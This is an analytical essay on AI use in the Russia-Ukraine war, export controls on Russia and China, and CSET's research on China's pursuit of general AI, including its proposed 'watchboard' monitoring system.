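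These drones are vulnerable to jamming if they depend on a radio link. One solution that doesn't require AI is to connect the drone to its operator by fibre-optic cable. Russia introduced such drones in 2024 and Ukraine quickly followed, according to International Policy Digest.

AI came into use more slowly, particularly on the Russian side. Russia Matters (2023), a Harvard-based website, found few if any visible examples of Russia using AI in the war, but reported that Ukraine was using it to combine satellite images, drone video and photographs taken on the ground. This supports Konaev's view that information processing was the most promising use of AI.

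Russia later made widespread use of AI modules that recognise targets and guide a drone through its final approach, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, which calls 2025 the turning point on the battlefield. Ukraine has also put AI guidance on some of its drones.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* goes further and concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone, but they did find a computer powerful enough to run AI software for perception and decisions. The missing parts alone would be weak evidence, since a drone can fly to preset coordinates without an operator. The computer makes the case much stronger, and nobody had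 physical evidence like this for the KUB-BLA.

Konaev's description of 2022 therefore looks accurate, but it went out of date within about three years. Her point about institutions has held up better. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Russia no longer prioritizes a single, all-embracing automated command system and, under the pressure of combat, has shifted effort to software for particular battlefield tasks. Konaev also worried in 2022 that analysts who had overestimated Russia would now underestimate it. CNAS's *Margarita "Rita" Konaev* lists a later article she wrote with Owen Daniels, "The Russians Are Getting Better".

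### The export controls on Russia

The controls on Russia were much broader than the later ones on China. *Russia Shifting Import Sources Amid U.S. and Allied Export Restrictions* (David, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that the United States and 37 allies and partners took part in the sanctions and export controls. The American rules allowed ordinary consumer goods but blocked even fairly simple technology with military uses. They also covered many goods made abroad, through the foreign direct product rule, and placed tighter restrictions on more than 100 Russian and Belarusian organisations.

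Emily Weinstein, a CSET research fellow, thought the early results of the export controls on Russia were impressive. Weinstein (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reported that American exports of the newly restricted goods had fallen by 95.9 percent from a year earlier. The White House said that two major Russian tank plants had stopped work for lack of foreign parts. A Russian government document warned that the country's economy could shrink by up to 12.4 percent that year.

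This evidence does not show that Russia was unable to get what it needed. The export figure measures what American companies stopped selling, and Russia could buy elsewhere. The claim about the tank plants came from a government that wanted the controls to look effective. The Russian economy shrank by less than 3 percent in 2022.

Weinstein also told the commission that, based only on public information, Beijing seemed to be taking care to comply, apart from a small number of Chinese companies. By January 2023, David and colleagues were documenting Russia's shift to new suppliers. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) called the Russian case the first real test of export controls this century and examined why they were hard to enforce.

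Weinstein did not think the same approach would work on China, which made far more of its own technology and was central to many supply chains. She also doubted that the allies would act together in the same way unless China invaded Taiwan.

### A new alliance for export controls

Weinstein still wanted to make the cooperation permanent. In May, she and Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, had proposed a new export control regime, a group of countries that agree on what to restrict. *COCOM's Daughter* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022) takes its name from the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. They wrote the article in their own names for a trade journal, although CSET also hosted an event on the idea, *A New Export Control Regime for the 21st Century*.

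Four export control regimes already existed, for missiles, nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. Russia belonged to three of them, and because all decisions required consensus, it could block new controls and even its own expulsion. In 2022 it was also chairing the missile regime. The regimes' purposes were also too narrow for Wolf and Weinstein, who wanted to use controls to respond to China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, or to keep surveillance tools from governments that would abuse them.

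Allies had long told Washington that their laws did not allow such controls. Wolf and Weinstein argued that the response to the invasion had proved allies could change those laws, and that they should act before the sense of urgency faded.

They proposed that willing countries first put in writing what they had already agreed to do about Russia, then draw up a charter. The group's first new joint control would probably cover otherwise unrestricted goods going to military users in countries under arms embargoes, including China. Members would get easier trade with one another and relief from most American controls on foreign-made goods. In return, they would have to hire more enforcement experts and pass laws that let them target particular countries.

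The main difficulty was China. Wolf and Weinstein admitted that few cases are as clear as one country invading another, and that the allies' economic and political ties with China were far more complicated. A control meant to stop China from dominating an industry might also protect the allies' own companies from competition. They insisted that the regime must not be used for protectionism, but left the question of which controls would count as protectionist for further study.

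Senior Commerce Department officials, including Secretary Gina Raimondo, supported a new regime and said they were working on one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Export Control Regime Could Reduce Trade Tensions, Counter China, Professor Says* (2022). But in October the administration imposed its chip controls on China unilaterally. Wolf and Weinstein had warned that unilateral controls might work for a while but were "eventually counterproductive and ineffective". Wolf defended the October controls anyway, but in *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the United Kingdom Parliament Committees* he still described the Russia rules as a new model for cooperation.

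## What did CSET report about China's pursuit of general AI?

Officials can design export controls more easily if they know what China is trying to build. In July 2022, a different group at CSET tried to find out using only public sources. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst and formerly the CIA's senior expert on openly available Chinese material, worked with Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist in Chinese science and technology, and with Daniel Chou and Brian Fleeger.

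*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the AI development plan that China's State Council issued in 2017. The plan aims to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030 and to win a "first mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues took this advantage to mean a lead that keeps growing, because AI may help to build better versions of itself.

### Why "general AI" and not "AGI"

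The usual English term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which most people define as a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Hannas and colleagues wanted to drop the term because it takes the human mind as the standard, and human thinking involves emotion, consciousness and morality. Developers who aim for that standard may try to build more than they need, and analysts who look for it may miss Chinese work that doesn't resemble a human mind.

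The four researchers used the term "general AI", following the word order of the standard Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which puts "general" before "artificial intelligence". They meant broadly capable AI that works autonomously in new situations, whether it is weaker than a human, comparable, or stronger.

That definition is sensible for people trying not to miss anything, but it sets no threshold for what counts as work on general AI. Hannas and colleagues admitted that no clear line separates ordinary AI from "advanced" AI, and that nobody has a measure of progress from one to the other. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as an example of software becoming more general. By that standard, almost any laboratory training a large language model is working towards general AI, so the claim that China is pursuing it is easy to prove and less alarming than it sounds.

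### Three paths, thirty entries

The researchers described five possible routes to general AI and tracked three. They left out re-running evolution on a computer until intelligence emerges, and designing a non-human kind of intelligence from scratch. They wrote that most Chinese AI scientists accepted this three-way division and that government documents had used it since 2016.

| Path | The idea | An example from the list |
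|---|---|---|
| Mainstream machine learning | Train ever larger models on ever more data | Alibaba's DAMO Academy, which released a model with 10 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) in 2021 |
| Brain-inspired AI | Borrow from the brain's structure, or copy a whole brain in software | An institute in Suzhou that maps mammal brains at high resolution |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Connect people to machines so that the pair can do more than either alone | NeuraMatrix, a company from Tsinghua University that develops brain implants |

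The list has ten entries for each path, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) appears twice, so there are 29 organisations. Hannas and colleagues chose them for their professional status, accomplishments, published research and declared intentions, which they judged from Chinese websites they trusted. They did not say how they weighed these criteria or which candidates they rejected.

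The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the clearest example of a openly declared Chinese effort to develop general AI. It was the first state AI institute in China with general AI in its name. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision scientist who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, leads it with backing from the science ministry and the city. The institute sought a "grand unified theory" of intelligence and planned to employ a thousand researchers.

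The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a separate body founded in 2018. Its best-known product was Wudao 2.0, a model comparable to GPT-3 that handled more than text. The academy presented it as a step towards machines that think like people.

These two examples don't fit the scheme well. Wudao 2.0 was a large model trained on a great deal of data, but its maker is on the brain-inspired list. Zhu's institute is on the list for mainstream methods that need a lot of data, although he argued for learning from small amounts. The third list includes a Shanghai hospital centre whose stated purpose was to treat depression and similar illnesses with implants. The researchers acknowledged that the paths merge in practice, but this overlap means the lists can't show how much effort China was putting into each.

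### How the watchboard was meant to work

The list was the raw material for a "watchboard", a system that would track signs of Chinese progress and issue alerts. Hannas and colleagues had built a prototype, which worked roughly like this:

1. Analysts start with the organisations on the list and the people who run them.
2. They add speakers from AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors of relevant papers in Chinese journals. All of this goes into a database of people, organisations and the links between them.
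3. They draw up warning signs. Some are general, such as bigger budgets, recruitment from abroad, the "disappearance" of a significant researcher, or a rise in the breeding of laboratory primates. Others are research topics, such as emulating a whole brain.
4. They turn the warning signs into keywords in English and Chinese, between 100 and 200 in all.
5. Software regularly runs the keywords against the database, CSET's merged corpus, and the internet, including news feeds. It removes duplicates and charts how often each term appears in the news.
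6. People who read Chinese go through the results, decide what matters and write it up.

The researchers called their published keywords a first attempt, and some need fixing. The Chinese term given for "architecture search", a method for designing neural networks, uses the word for the architecture of buildings. Another entry is "relative strength index (RSI)", a measure used by stock traders, but in AI those initials stand for recursive self-improvement, which is listed separately. Errors like these would produce many irrelevant alerts, and they support the researchers' view that people have to check what the software finds.

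### Why watch China?

Hannas and colleagues conceded that China was no more likely than half a dozen other countries to harm the United States with advanced AI. They wanted to watch it because it had declared a goal of leading the world, used AI for political repression, and had been slow to answer calls for information about COVID-19. That slowness made them doubt that China would be open about an AI accident. They added, as a practical reason, that projects about China were easier to fund.

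The researchers argued that good data would prevent panic. In the late 1950s, Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The researchers worried that someone would take Chinese boasts about AI at face value and start a crash programme, leading to a "dangerous and unnecessary" arms race. They wrote that this had nearly happened at least once already, citing a conversation with Jason Matheny, CSET's first director. Accurate data could also reveal chances to work with China on safety.

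The argument against a crash programme is sound, but other parts of the report could easily leave a reader wanting one. The report warned that too much caution could give China a lead that others might never close, and it ended by linking the survival of liberal democracy to how well democracies monitor Chinese technology.

### Xiamen and Wuhan

The researchers tested their methods on two cases and counted one as a success. Xiamen University had hosted an "artificial brain" project until about 2011, and a 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects left it out. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues searched again. They found a new AI institute with many permanent posts, a professor who had called one technical problem the key to AGI, and a visiting post for Ben Goertzel, a prominent American advocate of AGI. They also counted the papers Xiamen's researchers had written with organisations that had, or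 were expected to have, AGI programmes: 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with CASIA and 11 with Alibaba.

Those numbers show who worked with whom, as the researchers said themselves, but not that the papers were about general AI. The search found no "hot" AGI programme, but Hannas and colleagues thought this was probably "a distinction without a difference", since the university was moving towards such research anyway. If finding no programme almost confirms that one exists, it is hard to see what result would have been evidence against it.

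When the researchers ranked institutions by the number of AI papers they published in Chinese journals in 2020, they were surprised to find Wuhan University's School of Information Management second in the country, with 1,249. Two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20. But the school had ranked first in 2015, with 1,037 papers. Its output grew by a fifth over the next five years, while that of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which overtook it, grew by more than two thirds. The researchers were therefore surprised because of a gap in their knowledge, not because Wuhan had risen suddenly. The ranking also counts all AI papers, including routine ones.

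Better evidence came from a brain-mapping project led by a Wuhan professor, which had won a state grant of $10.2 million, nearly 90 times the average for the other brain and AI grants the researchers collected. In May 2021 a large AI computing centre opened in Wuhan, and CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" there. The researchers missed this at the time. A simple news alert would probably have caught it, which is a good argument for including at least news alerts in the watchboard.

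Announcements are weak evidence in both cases because they show what an institution wants people to believe it is aiming for, and Chinese laboratories had reason to echo a plan the state was funding. Papers and grants are better evidence that work is going on, but none of these sources shows whether the work succeeds. Hannas and colleagues said they were not yet trying to measure progress in numbers and did not compare China's future capabilities with other countries'.

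### What Chinese researchers expected

Hannas and colleagues also used surveys to argue that Chinese scientists took general AI seriously. In one survey of authors from two leading 2015 machine learning conferences, the median Chinese respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 28 years, compared with 76 years for the median American.

In 2020, CSET surveyed two groups of Chinese AI researchers, specialists in brain-inspired AI and researchers outside that field. Of all respondents, 74 percent said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, compared with 83 percent of the specialists. The non-specialists split evenly between those who expected AGI in five to ten years and those who thought it would take longer. The specialists leaned towards longer.

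The report omits the number of respondents and how CSET chose them. The questions were mainly about brain-inspired AI and covered human-level AGI, an idea the researchers had set aside. The researchers called the data "indeterminate" and concluded only that Chinese scientists could imagine general AI arriving fairly soon.

### Reading the papers themselves

In July 2023 CSET published a sequel, *China's Cognitive AI Research*. Hannas, Chang and Chou, joined by the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, this time examined what Chinese scientists had published rather than what they claimed. They searched for work on a dozen topics they considered steps towards AGI, such as reasoning, memory and learning from few examples. Several rounds of expert selection left 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

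They concluded that China's claims were genuine, the talent was widely spread, Beijing was the main centre, and foreign partners helped but did not drive the work. Of the 20 organisations on the first two lists from 2022, 17 appeared in the collection. Those 17 averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions, which suggests that the organisations originally listed were active ones.

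The collection is weaker evidence about China as a whole. The researchers searched for papers on certain topics and discarded thousands on routine applications, so they could expect to find papers on every topic. They did not run a similar search for another country. They also credited five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or about 70 percent of the total, but they added up the institutions' separate counts, so a paper written jointly by two of them was counted twice. No Wuhan institution was in the top twelve. The researchers suggested that Beijing might do the research and Wuhan the testing and deployment.

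They also acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the expert selection and that copying human cognition might not be the quickest route to AGI. Large language models were "not a specific focus", although ChatGPT had appeared eight months earlier.

### Does China actually want AGI?

Some specialists thought this kind of work took Chinese ambitions too literally. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, said in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Americans consistently overestimate China's AI capabilities, partly because of the 2017 plan. Chang, by contrast, called China's goal of leading the world by 2030 "plausible, even probable" in *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*, an interview with Kuo (2024).

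CSET was divided. Helen Toner, the critical reader of the 2022 report, wrote a 2023 article with Ding and Jenny Xiao called "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess". According to Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, the article argued that America was far enough ahead to slow down for a while for safety. They called this reasonable, but said nobody had the data to know how long the lead would last.

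Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disputes the common view that the Chinese government cares about using AI in factories and public services and leaves AGI to the Americans. He points out that the 2017 plan mentions theories of general AI, that Beijing's city government published measures in 2023 to explore "new paths" to it, and that Shanghai set up its own programme in 2025. He thinks Chinese leaders see AGI research and everyday applications as supporting each other.

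The local documents are his best evidence because they name general AI (AGI) as the goal. He has to infer that goal from President Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI, which did not use the term. The German think tank MERICS (2026) is more cautious in discussing robots and other AI with a physical body. It says Chinese policymakers see benefits in them that include growth, economic and military power, and "possibly" AGI.

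Much of this depends on how *tongyong rengong zhineng* is translated. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues insisted that the phrase need not mean human-level AI, and hoped that a Chinese version modelled on the English "AGI" would not catch on. By 2025 they were still translating the same phrase, but were using "AGI" in their titles and defining it by human abilities. A Chinese official who promises *tongyong rengong zhineng* may mean a machine that equals people at everything, or just a more versatile chatbot. There is strong evidence that China wants general AI in the 2022 sense, but much weaker evidence that its leaders are organising a race to human-level AI.

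### Which path got anywhere?

Hannas has increasingly argued that China's advantage may lie outside large language models. He told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody would get human-equivalent AI just by making models bigger, and that AI would eventually need a body. He estimated that 30 to 40 percent of Chinese state spending on AGI might go to alternatives to large language models. But he based this on the number of funding items in government documents, not the amounts, and said nobody knew the real figures.

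In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) studied a city they had previously overlooked. Researchers there were building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people, to predict how policies would work and help govern the city. Its developers also hoped that AI would become more intelligent by learning from real life. This supports the suspicion that Wuhan mattered, though most of the evidence comes from the project's promoters.

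In December, Hannas, Chang and colleagues extended the argument to robots, drones and vehicles in *China's Embodied AI* (2025). They said that China saw no conflict between building useful machines and pursuing AGI, because machines that act in the world would learn from it. They conceded that embodiment would not automatically lead to AGI and might only produce better robots.

So far mainstream machine learning has done far better than the other two paths. China's leading models in late 2026 are large language models, some months behind the strongest American ones, and neither brain emulation nor brain-computer interfaces have produced a comparable general system. Even embodied AI relies on mainstream machine learning. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist who runs one of the brain research centres on the 2022 list, expects a language model to serve as the robot's brain. The 2025 paper's claim that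 such models have "limited reasoning ability" is no longer true of the best ones. Hannas could still be right that they will eventually need something more, and American limits on chip sales give China another reason to look for it.

The 2022 list included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, but not DeepSeek, which did not exist until 2023. The watchboard was meant to identify such newcomers.

### What became of the watchboard

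Hannas and colleagues had asked for a team of about eleven people to run it, and offered their methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation that would adopt them. The 2023 sequel described their labour-intensive approach as "not sustainable" without more automation and institutional backing. That December, Hannas and Chang told senators that no country outside China had a robust, dedicated effort to monitor Chinese science. They described the work of think tanks, including their own, as "short-term, sporadic, and forgotten days after they are published". Congressional committees had liked the idea of a national centre, but the plan stalled over who would own it.

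There is no sign that the prototype became a permanent warning system, and Hannas and colleagues were still calling for a broad monitoring effort in December 2025. The closest thing CSET offers the public is Scout, a tool from September 2023 that collects, tags and summarises Chinese-language writing on science and technology. According to ETO, readers can get its updates by email daily, weekly or monthly. Scout helps English speakers follow the news from China, but they have to judge whether any of it is a warning.
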